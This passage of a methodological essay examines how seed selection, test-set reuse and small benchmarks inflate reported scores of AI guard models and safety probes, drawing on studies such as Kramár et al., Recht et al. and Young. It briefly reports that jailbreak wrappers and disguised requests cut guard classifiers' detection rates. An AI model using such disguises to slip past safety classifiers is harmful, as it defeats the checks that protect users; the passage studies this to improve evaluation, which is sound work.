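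| Seeds tried (K) | Best minus average AUROC | κ | Gain divided by κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 1.16 | 0.0103 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 1.54 | 0.0104 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 1.97 | 0.0107 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 2.25 | 0.0107 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 2.51 | 0.0104 |

The last column is almost constant, so the formula fits well with a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0105. Logistic regression showed no gain at any K because its training reaches the same solution with every seed.

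Roth's other seed results don't agree with this one. A separate experiment puts the gain from the best of ten seeds at 0.045, nearly three times the 0.016 found here, though Roth quotes both figures for datasets of around 1,900 rows. A third experiment, a placebo, found a median standard deviation between random forest seeds of only 0.0027, which would imply a gain of about 0.004. Some of the difference may come from comparing means with medians, but the highest estimate is about ten times the lowest. Roth has not yet published the raw results that might explain the difference. The 0.016 seems the safest estimate because it comes from a series that fits the theory.

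The disagreement matters because Roth uses the seed results to estimate how much of the 0.040 is luck. The method assumes that the gain from picking seeds is pure noise, and subtracts a matching amount from the gain from picking configurations. Roth did this at several sizes by subsampling the larger datasets:

| Rows | Gain from best of 10 configurations | Gain from best of 10 seeds | Share that Roth attributes to noise |
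|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 8% |

Roth concludes that about 90% of the gain is noise at the typical dataset size, and that this noise has mostly disappeared at 5,000 rows. The general direction is surely right, but I would not put much weight on the 90% figure.

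Up to 2,000 rows, the gain from picking seeds is larger than the total gain it is supposed to be part of. Noise should also shrink inversely with the square root of the number of rows, which would take the seed gain from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to about 0.037 at 5,000, but it fell to 0.007. The set of datasets changes between those two sizes, from 239 to about 150, so size is probably not the only cause of the drop. In the main experiment, the gain from choosing among ten configurations had almost no correlation with dataset size (−0.04). A gain from luck should shrink on large datasets, so a good part of this one was probably real.

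Guard developers often work at the small end of this range. For example, the validation data of Kramár and colleagues contain 483 short attacks and 80 that span several turns of conversation.

Two smaller results from Roth also bear on ordinary development. Using test data to decide when to stop training raised AUROC by 0.008 on average and inflated it on 76% of datasets. A guard team does much the same when it keeps the checkpoint with the best score. Roth also compared logistic regression with a random forest on 100 datasets, and in 31% of cases the winner depended on which of six common metrics was used.

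### Error bars that are too narrow

The usual confidence interval for cross-validation may not reveal these problems. Roth computed this interval, which is the mean of the five fold scores plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √5, on half of each dataset and checked whether it contained the AUROC measured on the other half. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained it only 55% of the time.

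One reason is that five scores are too few to estimate their spread well. Using a t-distribution to allow for this raised coverage to 70%. Another is that the five models share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent and dividing by √5 makes the interval too narrow. Without that division, coverage reached 87%. Coverage was no better on larger datasets, staying at 56% or 57% in every size band.

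The test somewhat understates coverage, because the AUROC on the rows set aside is also an estimate. If the two halves are equally noisy, even a perfect 95% interval would contain the second half's score only about 83% of the time. True coverage is therefore probably above 55%, though still well below 95%.

None of these selection experiments used a neural network, and Roth leaves open whether the inflation would be the same size on text. The experiments support the claims that choosing on test data inflates scores almost everywhere and that the formula for the best of K seeds works, but we can't use them to correct a guard model's scores.

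### One hundred seeds per probe

Kramár and colleagues studied an actual safety classifier, recording the validation and test loss (the weighted error described earlier) of all 100 seeds for each probe design. No prompt appears in both sets, and the sets contain different kinds of data. For example, the ordinary traffic in the validation set has nothing to do with coding, while in the test set it is all coding requests.

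The designs differ in how they combine information from the tokens (word fragments) of an input. A linear probe scores each token and takes the mean or a moving average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. A rolling attention probe does this within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest-scoring window, while a MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring single tokens. For each design, the table gives the test loss of the seed with the median validation loss, the seed with the lowest validation loss, and the seed that did best on the test set.

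| Probe design | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation data | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Rolling attention, read with MultiMax | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
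| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Rolling attention, 20 heads, read with MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Linear, moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Choosing the seed on validation data cut test loss by 0.008 on average. Two unstable designs (the last two with MultiMax in the table) account for about 70% of that reduction. The median reduction was only 0.003, and for the moving-average probe the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median seed.

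The choice of design mattered far more than the choice of seed. Replacing the mean linear probe with the best design cut the median seed's loss from 0.064 to 0.027, a reduction more than ten times the median benefit of choosing a seed. The researchers advise developers to focus on architecture and to run several seeds mainly to avoid ending up with a bad one.

The right-hand column shows the results if they had chosen seeds on the test set. The standard attention probe would have ranked second instead of sixth, and its loss of 0.018 would have been lower than the 0.022 of the rolling attention probe, which they eventually selected. With seeds chosen on validation data, the rolling probe has the lower loss, 0.026 compared with 0.035. The two comparisons use the same models, data and metric, and differ only in the rule for picking the seed.

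### What the bootstrap can separate

Kramár and colleagues used the bootstrap to test whether the ranking of designs was due to luck. For each design, they drew 100 runs with replacement from its 100 recorded runs, so some runs appeared more than once and others not at all. They kept the drawn run with the lowest validation loss and noted its test loss. Repeating this many times for two designs shows how often one beats the other on test loss.

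The researchers' selected probe beat the linear probes in every resample, the standard attention probe in more than 99.6% and the MultiMax probe in more than 99.9%. It was about level with the version read with MultiMax, winning 48% of resamples, and with AlphaEvolve's design, winning 51%. The researchers concluded that they had found a group of good designs but could not name the best one. That conclusion is much more useful than a ranking by test loss, which would have put their selected probe behind both of the designs it was level with.

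The run with the lowest validation loss appears in about 63% of bootstrap resamples and is selected whenever it appears. One of the three best runs on validation data is selected in about 95% of resamples, so a comparison of two designs with 100 seeds each depends mostly on about three runs of each design. The researchers recognised this problem when drawing error bars and smoothed the distribution to reduce it.

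The other limit is that they resampled seeds but kept the test items fixed, and some of the test sets are small. On 812 ordinary long inputs, the selected probe's false positive rate of 1.23% is ten false alarms, and AlphaEvolve's 1.72% is fourteen. A different sample of long inputs could easily reverse that order.

The weights in the loss also affect the ranking. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight they used later. The resulting probes missed too many attacks, so the researchers changed the weight once and published both sets of results. Under the earlier weights, the standard attention probe has a slightly lower loss than AlphaEvolve's final design (0.94% against 0.96%). Under the later weights, AlphaEvolve's design has a much lower loss (2.53% against 3.53%). Its advantage may also come partly from the search that produced it, because the search could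 score designs on some long inputs, a kind of data that the main comparison reserves for testing.

Kramár and colleagues repeated the seed experiment on public datasets, using the activations of a small open model, Gemma 2 9B. The best of 100 seeds beat the median seed by 0.011 AUROC on average. They picked the best seed on the test data, so 0.011 is an upper limit on the gain from choosing a seed. The best design beat the linear probe by 0.109, about ten times as much, but partly because the linear probe was poorly tuned. Its median AUROC was 0.814, whereas earlier researchers had reached 0.944 on the same data with logistic regression, which is also linear. Kramár and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training settings that suited larger probes.

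### Guard models trained more than once

Repeated runs are less common for guard models, which cost more to train, and the repeats that developers report vary different things. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports three training runs of a guard called LR-Guard, each with a different seed. LR-Guard's teacher, an earlier guard, writes out the case for and against a prompt before giving a verdict. LR-Guard learns to make the same comparison in its internal activations, which is much faster. Each run trained new small add-on weights, while the underlying 8-billion-parameter model, the teacher and the data stayed the same.

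| Training data | Test data | Teacher's F1 | LR-Guard's mean F1 | Standard deviation over 3 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.23 | 88.00 | 0.55 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 84.23 | 82.91 | 0.62 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.81 | 70.38 | 0.53 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.85 | 82.28 | 0.15 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 89.10 | 88.87 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 67.98 | 69.25 | 1.05 |
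| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 78.86 | 79.36 | 0.51 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 73.39 | 73.80 | 0.54 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 82.30 | 83.69 | 0.42 |

LR-Guard's mean is higher than the teacher's score in six of the nine comparisons. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the mean, and the 95% interval excludes the teacher's score in only two of those six. The interval also doesn't include variation from the teacher's own training. In one comparison, the guard trained on ToxicChat beats its teacher on WildGuardMix by 0.41 points on average, but with the first seed alone it scores 73.18, which is 0.21 points below the teacher.

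The repeats in *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cover less of the training procedure. TRACE uses a language model's activations to estimate, as the model writes, whether its reply is becoming harmful. The first main stage of training learns a codebook of 800 recurring activation patterns, and the second trains a small detector on the resulting sequences of patterns. Between the two stages, the researchers searched 100 combinations of detector settings for each dataset. The repeats retrain the detector with three seeds but always use the first seed's codebook and the settings that won the search. The spread between these runs therefore leaves out variation from the codebook and the search, and someone who rebuilt TRACE from scratch should expect more variation.

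TRACE scores higher than Kelp, a rival detector, in five of six comparisons of F1 during generation, by 0.014 to 0.096, and trails by 0.001 in the sixth. A different codebook could plausibly reverse the smallest differences, but probably not the largest.

The repeats reported for StepGuard, another guardrail, re-score one fixed set of weights. They can show whether the verdicts are stable between scoring runs, but they don't measure training variation, so retraining the model could still give a different result.

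### Reversals and tuned thresholds

A 2026 study of model immunization, which aims to make a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes, compared two methods, RepNoise and BECON, on three seeds. RepNoise did better on the first seed and BECON did better on the other two, so the first run alone would have led to the opposite conclusion from the one most runs supported. Three runs are still too few to show which method is better, because if two methods are equally good, three seeds will split two to one in three cases out of four.

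Retraining also can't reveal a bias that every run shares. In a histopathology study, where models classify tissue on microscope slides, tuning the thresholds on the evaluation slides raised F1 by 0.016, more than the 0.011 spread between seeds. Every retrained model would get a similar increase if the team tuned its threshold on the same slides.

### Whether a lucky seed is a better model

Variation between seeds may be mostly harmless. In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) repeatedly trained standard image classifiers, whose test scores varied noticeably from run to run. Jordan split the test images into two halves and found that, for fully trained networks, the runs that did best on one half were hardly more likely than other runs to do best on the other. Most of the variation came from the finite test set, and the networks' accuracy on new images of the same kind was almost identical.

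Some runs score higher than others because of the borderline items. Every run gets the easy items right, but each gets some of the borderline ones right and others wrong, almost as if by chance. On a test set of 1,000 items, these chance differences don't cancel out exactly. Over a very large number of items, they would cancel almost completely.

A few repeated runs can check whether some runs are truly better than others. Let p be the share of runs that classify a given item correctly, and n the number of items. If random variation between runs is independent across items, the variance in accuracy between runs is the sum of p(1 − p) over all items, divided by n². Only variance beyond that amount suggests that some runs are truly better.

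Jordan also argues that such variation is unavoidable when the runs are well calibrated as a group. For a classifier with two labels, the reasoning is short. Suppose a share q of the runs flag an item as unsafe, and suppose that among all items with this q, a share q really are unsafe. A run is wrong about such an item with probability 2q(1 − q), counting both misses and false alarms. The variance of its correctness on the item is q(1 − q), which is half as much. Averaged over the whole test set, this gives

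variance of accuracy between runs = error rate / 2n

With 1,000 items and an error rate of 0.15, the standard deviation between seeds would be 0.009, even if every run were equally accurate on new data.

The results for LR-Guard are consistent with this. The WildGuardMix test set has about 1,700 prompts. Given that size and the error rates of Islam and colleagues' three guards, the formula predicts standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points of accuracy. The observed standard deviations in F1 are 0.19, 0.54 and 0.62 points. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and F1 is not the same as accuracy, but these figures give no reason to think that one seed produced a truly better guard.

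If Jordan is right, an operator loses nothing by deploying the highest-scoring of ten seeds, because it will perform about as well as the other nine. But its published score would be too high, by about 1.3 points in the example with 1,000 items, and developers often present margins of that size as progress. The inflated score harms users indirectly, when it leads someone to adopt a new recipe that is no better than the old one, or slightly worse.

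### Where seeds really differ

Jordan's result concerns overall accuracy on new data of the same kind, and it does not hold for every model. In the Reimers and Gurevych experiment described earlier, well over 5% of pairs of runs from the same recipe differed significantly at the 5% level, so some of those older text-labelling networks really were better than others.

The probes of Kramár and colleagues give more direct evidence, from safety data with a deliberate distribution shift. The validation and test sets share no prompts, so luck on individual validation prompts cannot carry over to the test set. For one of the unstable designs, the seed chosen on validation data still had a test loss of 0.045, compared with 0.076 for the median seed. Some seeds of that design were clearly better than others, and selecting on validation data helped find them.

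Validation data can also miss such differences. On the test set, the best seed of the standard attention probe has a loss of 0.018, while the median seed has 0.038. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this gap of 0.020. Most of the sampling error in this loss comes from the 812 ordinary long inputs, which carry about two fifths of the weight. At a false positive rate of 1%, they contribute a standard error of about 0.0015, so the luckiest of 100 equally good seeds would have its loss lowered by roughly 0.004 by chance.

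The likelier explanation is that training left the probe's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs largely to chance. Its training data contained no long inputs, and the version chosen on validation data missed most of the attacks hidden in them. Seeds that perform equally well on short prompts may perform very differently on long ones, and a validation set of short prompts cannot distinguish them. Choosing the seed with the best validation score would then carry a risk, since the operator might unknowingly install one of the worse ones. The researchers suggest that validation data with a better mix of inputs might bring the chosen seed's performance closer to that of the best one.

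## What happens when reused benchmarks are replaced by new data

Researchers can also look for selection noise by collecting new test items and rescoring published classifiers on them. If years of reuse had inflated the old scores, the new scores should be lower, and the models tuned longest should drop the most. Researchers have done this most carefully for image recognition, where the results were more reassuring than one would expect from the theory of adaptive reuse.

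### Two image benchmarks, remade

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared models for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they used photos uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals.

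Every model scored lower, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the rankings barely changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
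| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test sets. If that tuning had produced gains only on the old images, further progress on them would have brought less and less progress on the new ones.

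The ImageNet results are good evidence about large differences between models, since the original accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, but much weaker evidence about small ones. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original images, but the two were level on the new ones, where each score has a margin of error of nearly a point. A guard model's half-point lead over its rival is about as small and might also disappear on new data.

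### Why a lower score need not mean overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the fall into an effect of reuse, a difference between the old and new kinds of image, and sampling error. Sampling error is too small to matter here, at about one point either way for 10,000 images. To see how much the kind of image matters, they made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos. At least ten crowd workers had looked at each photo and said whether it belonged to its class. The three sets differ in how many workers had to agree:

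| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet the same models' average accuracy varied by 14 points across the sets. Choosing slightly clearer photos eliminated the entire fall in accuracy. Photo clarity does not fully explain the fall on the matched set, because workers agreed about those images as often as about the original ones (0.71). Their leading hypothesis is that the images differ in some other way, but they could not say what made the new ones harder.

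They also offer a simple model of how harder images would affect scores. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. If every new image is harder by the same amount, then Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by that amount for every classifier. This fits the CIFAR-10 results closely. On that scale, the best model goes from 2.14 to 1.70 and the random-features model from 1.06 to 0.62, and both fall by 0.45 before rounding. The same added difficulty lowers the best model's accuracy by 3 points and the random-features model's by 12.5, because the better model has fewer borderline images. The slope of 1.7 is therefore weak evidence for Recht and colleagues' reading that better models cope better with new data, but it does count against a penalty that grows with tuning.

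Reuse could still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount. Recht and colleagues say testing for this would require new images from exactly the same distribution as the old ones, which collecting data separately can't guarantee.

### 120 contests with a hidden half

The contest website Kaggle has been collecting such data for years. It usually splits each contest's test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every submission but don't see their private score until the contest ends. Because the split is random, both parts contain the same kind of items, so any gap between the two scores comes from reuse or sampling error.

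Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, most of which Roelofs and colleagues traced to very small test sets or to splits that weren't really random. One of the five used brain recordings from only seven people, so its roughly 4,000 test items contained far less information than the same number of independent items would.

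An average over all submissions can hide selection noise, however, since most submissions are not winners. The top 10% of submissions by public score are a better place to look. Among the four most popular accuracy contests, two showed a gap of about one point in this group, and in one of those two the private scores were the higher ones. Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. Each team's first submission fitted this chance model best and the top 10% fitted it worst, which is the pattern one would expect from mild overfitting. (Submissions that resemble each other could also distort this test.)

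Later work on Kaggle is broadly consistent with this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together over a contest, with considerable variation. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, found that some submissions overfit the public leaderboard, so it grades agents against the private one.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that reusing a benchmark rarely causes serious problems in ordinary practice and typically changes accuracy by less than one percentage point. They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to guard against these effects.

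### Why rankings survive reuse

Part of the explanation may be that developers only react to clear new records, and so behave as if they were using the Ladder. Another part is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. This happened on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of images and wrong on the same 4.7%, so these images can't help one model overtake another by luck.

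The earlier formula for versions that share their mistakes, κ(K) × √(d / 2n), gives a rough estimate of how much similarity between models reduces the inflation of the best score. Suppose 60 equally good models disagree on 15% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The best score would then be about 0.3 points too high. If models of the same accuracy made independent mistakes, they would disagree on about 37% of images, and the best score would be 0.4 to 0.5 points too high. The number of images has a much larger effect. With 500 images and the same 15% disagreement, the best score would be 2.8 points too high.

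Mania and colleagues calculate how many models can be scored on ImageNet with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, assuming nobody used earlier scores to design the models. The standard bound allows 257,397 models. Accounting for similarity between the models makes the number about four times as large, and a stronger assumption about shared easy images raises it to around 100 million. If a guard model with a true recall of 0.85 is scored once on 500 harmful prompts, its measured recall will be off by more than one point over half the time.

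### Whether guard models have the same protection

Guard benchmarks are usually much smaller than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. They may also contain fewer independent examples than their size implies, as with the seven brain-recording subjects. If 500 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) reuse the same dozen templates, a guard that happens to handle one template well gains on dozens of items at once.

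Feldman and colleagues proved that worst-case overfitting to a reused test set is more severe with only two classes, but having two classes doesn't seem to cause overfitting by itself. Kaggle's Dogs vs. Cats contest had two classes, 3,750 public images and 1,225 submissions, and it was not among the five outliers. The number of sub-scores is more worrying, because Kaggle ranks submissions by a single score and guard developers usually look at many.

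Versions of one guard are probably similar to each other, but this is less certain for guards from different companies, which use different definitions of harm. Mania and colleagues leave open whether their finding extends beyond images.

The image and Kaggle results make it unlikely that ordinary reuse alone produced guard-model gains of ten or twenty points. Roelofs and colleagues can reasonably call an error of up to one point small, but many of the improvements that guard developers report are no larger.

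### Ten guards on newly written prompts

Reported drops in guard models' accuracy on new prompts are much larger than this. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B went from 56.2% to 49.7%, the smallest drop of the nine that Young lists.

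These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are safe and only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that passes nearly everything gets a lot of credit on the first set and almost none on the second. Young also reports each guard's accuracy on all the harmful prompts and on all the safe ones. With only ten safe prompts in the new set, these totals determine recall on each set to within a few points:

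| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama-Guard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed. Nearly all of that loss comes from the change in the mix of safe and harmful prompts. But Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than 50 points, far more than Young's margin of error of about 8 points for the new prompts could explain.

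Selection noise is also too small to explain most of the fall. On 800 harmful prompts, the best of 1,000 versions that all have a true recall of 0.9 would score only about 3 points too high, even if their chance errors were independent.

Training overlap is one possible explanation for the gap. If a guard's training data contained the public prompts, or close copies of them, the guard could have learned those prompts without learning to recognise similar attacks. This is quite plausible, since one of Young's public sources is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online in 2022 and 2023, and at least one guard team has trained on that collection. But Young has no direct evidence of overlap for Qwen3Guard and accepts that the gap can't prove it.

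The new prompts also differ in style. The public ones include blunt requests, such as one for a phishing email, while 75 of the 145 new ones present the request as research or company business. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, show how much disguising a request can affect a classifier even when overlap and selection play no part. They trained a small classifier on the attention patterns of a Llama model, using prompts from one dataset, and froze it. They then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from another dataset, JailbreakBench, none of which they had used to build the classifier. Its AUROC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones fell from 0.936 on the plain requests to 0.803 when the same requests were put inside jailbreak wrappers.

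Young's results on public data support the same conclusion. Averaged over the guards, error rates were between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories but 57% on older jailbreaks collected online. Both sources were public, so publication alone does not seem to make prompts easy.

Some of the new labels are debatable. Young expects a guard to refuse a customer who asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. The "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and Young's error table counts a guard as wrong if it passes such cases. Many guard developers would call both requests safe. Young's annotators agreed closely with each other, but that only shows that they applied the study's policy consistently, and Qwen3Guard may have been applying a different policy.

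The new prompts came from the study itself, and Young acknowledges that this may have favoured styles of attack expected to succeed. Because the prompts reflect one study's ideas, the result doesn't estimate how Qwen3Guard would do on new attacks in general. Separating the effect of overlap from that of disguise would require writing and scoring new prompts as blunt as the public ones. Young's set has ten such direct requests, too few to settle the question, and the published error rates by category omit them.

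Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little their scores fall on new data. That would favor guards that already perform poorly, since a guard that flagged prompts at random would show no fall in recall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's recall held steady, but it already missed about half of the harmful public prompts and got a third of the safe ones wrong. Young also reports that it correctly refused 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed 12.5%. The scoring program apparently couldn't read the remaining replies as verdicts, so even the steady recall is hard to interpret.

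### A perfect score that fell to zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger fall in *GuardNet*. They tested protectai-v2, a 184-million-parameter detector of prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors. They take this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not recognise newer ones.

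But JBB-Behaviors is the plain list of requests in JailbreakBench. Luo and colleagues describe it as 100 harmful goals and 100 benign ones, and they had to add the jailbreak wrappers themselves. A typical harmful item asks for a defamatory article about a US president, but doesn't try to override any instructions. An injection detector that lets it through is arguably working correctly, and this one flagged almost nothing on the list, with an FPR of 0.01 and a recall of 0.00. The two scores come from different tasks, so the fall isn't evidence of memorisation.

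The zero also cannot be the highest F1 over all thresholds, which is how Neves and colleagues label it in their column heading. A threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667 on a set that is half harmful. Their own system, GuardNet, has an F1 of 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, only 0.047 higher.

GuardNet's scores show some effects of selection. On the 50 prompts, its F1 was about 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65, the best threshold for those prompts. The team had also used this set to compare successive versions. On JBB-Behaviors, F1 then fell by about 0.21. Neves and colleagues warn that such tuning produces optimistic scores, but the task also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was selection noise.

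### Testing in private and publishing the best

Fresh test items don't prevent selection noise if developers can see several scores and publish only one. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put questions to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine a public ranking. Users keep supplying new questions, so there is no fixed test set to memorise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The analysis covered 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, according to a summary by Cohere, an AI company that describes the work as its own research.

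The formula for the best of K implies that if all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had an independent standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high through luck. Real differences between the versions could add much more, since a company can pick the one whose style appeals most to the site's voters. That gain would persist in a fresh round of votes on the same site, but might not carry over to other uses.

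Singh and colleagues also found that training on data from the site can raise performance on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. This gain comes from learning what the site's users ask and prefer, and is separate from any gain from choosing a version that scored well by chance.

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputes parts of the analysis. It rejects the claim that testing before release can add 100 points or more to a model's rating. It also says that the paper left out openly released models such as Llama and Gemma, and that open models make up 40.9% of the leaderboard rather than the paper's 8.8%. The share of open models doesn't affect whether choosing the best of several private scores inflates the published one. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company, then called LMArena, also thanked the researchers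 and promised improvements. Its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) limits the public ranking to generally available models. That rule addresses a related problem. As Simon Willison pointed out on his blog, the Llama 4 model that topped the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. The rule doesn't by itself stop a company from trying many versions and releasing the best one.

Guard developers can do the same thing without special access. The labels of most public guard benchmarks can be downloaded, so a team can score as many versions as it likes without anyone else knowing how many there were.

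### What would isolate selection

New data can measure selection noise only if the new items are collected by the same procedure as the old ones. Ideally, according to Recht and colleagues, a dataset's makers would randomly split one large collection and keep one part hidden for several years. They knew of no such hidden part for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The set that Oblakov and colleagues held back was composed differently, so it doesn't meet this standard either.

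For a guard model, the makers of a benchmark would gather all the prompts at once and have the same people label them under the same policy before splitting them. The split should keep the same proportions of safe and harmful prompts, languages and attack types in both parts. Developers would then work with the open part as usual. Once they had frozen their chosen version, someone would score it on both parts, together with a baseline that nobody had tuned on either:

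estimated inflation = (winner − baseline on the open part) − (winner − baseline on the hidden part)

Subtracting the baseline removes most of the chance difference in difficulty between the parts. The result would still be misleading if the winner's training data included the open prompts but not those in the other part, so the developers would need to search that data for copies. If prompts built from the same template appear in both parts, a version that happens to suit the template will do well on both, and the comparison won't reveal that its success was partly luck. Putting all of a template's prompts in one part solves this, but it requires many templates to keep the two parts from differing too much by chance.

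The hidden part also has to be large. In the earlier example with 500 harmful prompts and 10% disagreement, the best of 20 versions scored 0.019 too high, and the gap between two classifiers had a standard error of 0.014. A hidden part of that size would be too small to distinguish an inflation of 0.019 from zero. With 5,000 harmful prompts, the standard error would be about 0.0045.

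## Estimating the uncertainty of a difference between two classifiers

The uncertainty of a gain depends on whether the claim is about two trained models or the recipes used to train them. For the models, it is how much the gap would vary on other items, and for the recipes it also includes how much the gap would vary with other seeds. An error bar can describe either kind of variation or both, so readers can't tell what "±0.8" means unless the report specifies which.

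### Seeds, items and their interaction

Suppose a team trains an old and a new recipe with S seeds each, pairs up the runs, and scores every model on the same N items. For each pair and each item, the difference is 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The measured gain is the average of these S × N differences. It can miss the true gain because some pairs of runs favour the new recipe across the board, because some items favour it whatever the seed, and because some seeds happen to suit some items. With V for the variance of each effect, the variance of the measured gain is

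V(seed) / S + V(item) / N + V(seed × item) / (S × N)

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies this formula to game-playing agents and adds a term for models whose answers vary between runs.

In a hypothetical example, the gain varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so V(seed) is 0.0001. The two models in a pair disagree on 10% of items, and the resulting variance of 0.10 consists of 0.04 for items and 0.06 for the interaction.

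| Seeds per recipe | Items | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 500 | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 500 | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 50,000 | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.4 points |

With 500 items, training more seeds can't bring the standard error below 0.9 points, because the item term does not contain S. With one seed, collecting more items can't bring it below one point. If the claim is only about the two trained models, the seed term drops out, and the standard error with 500 items is 1.4 points. If the claim is about the recipes on these exact 500 items, the item term drops out. This is the claim that a standard deviation over seeds supports, though few developers want to make it.

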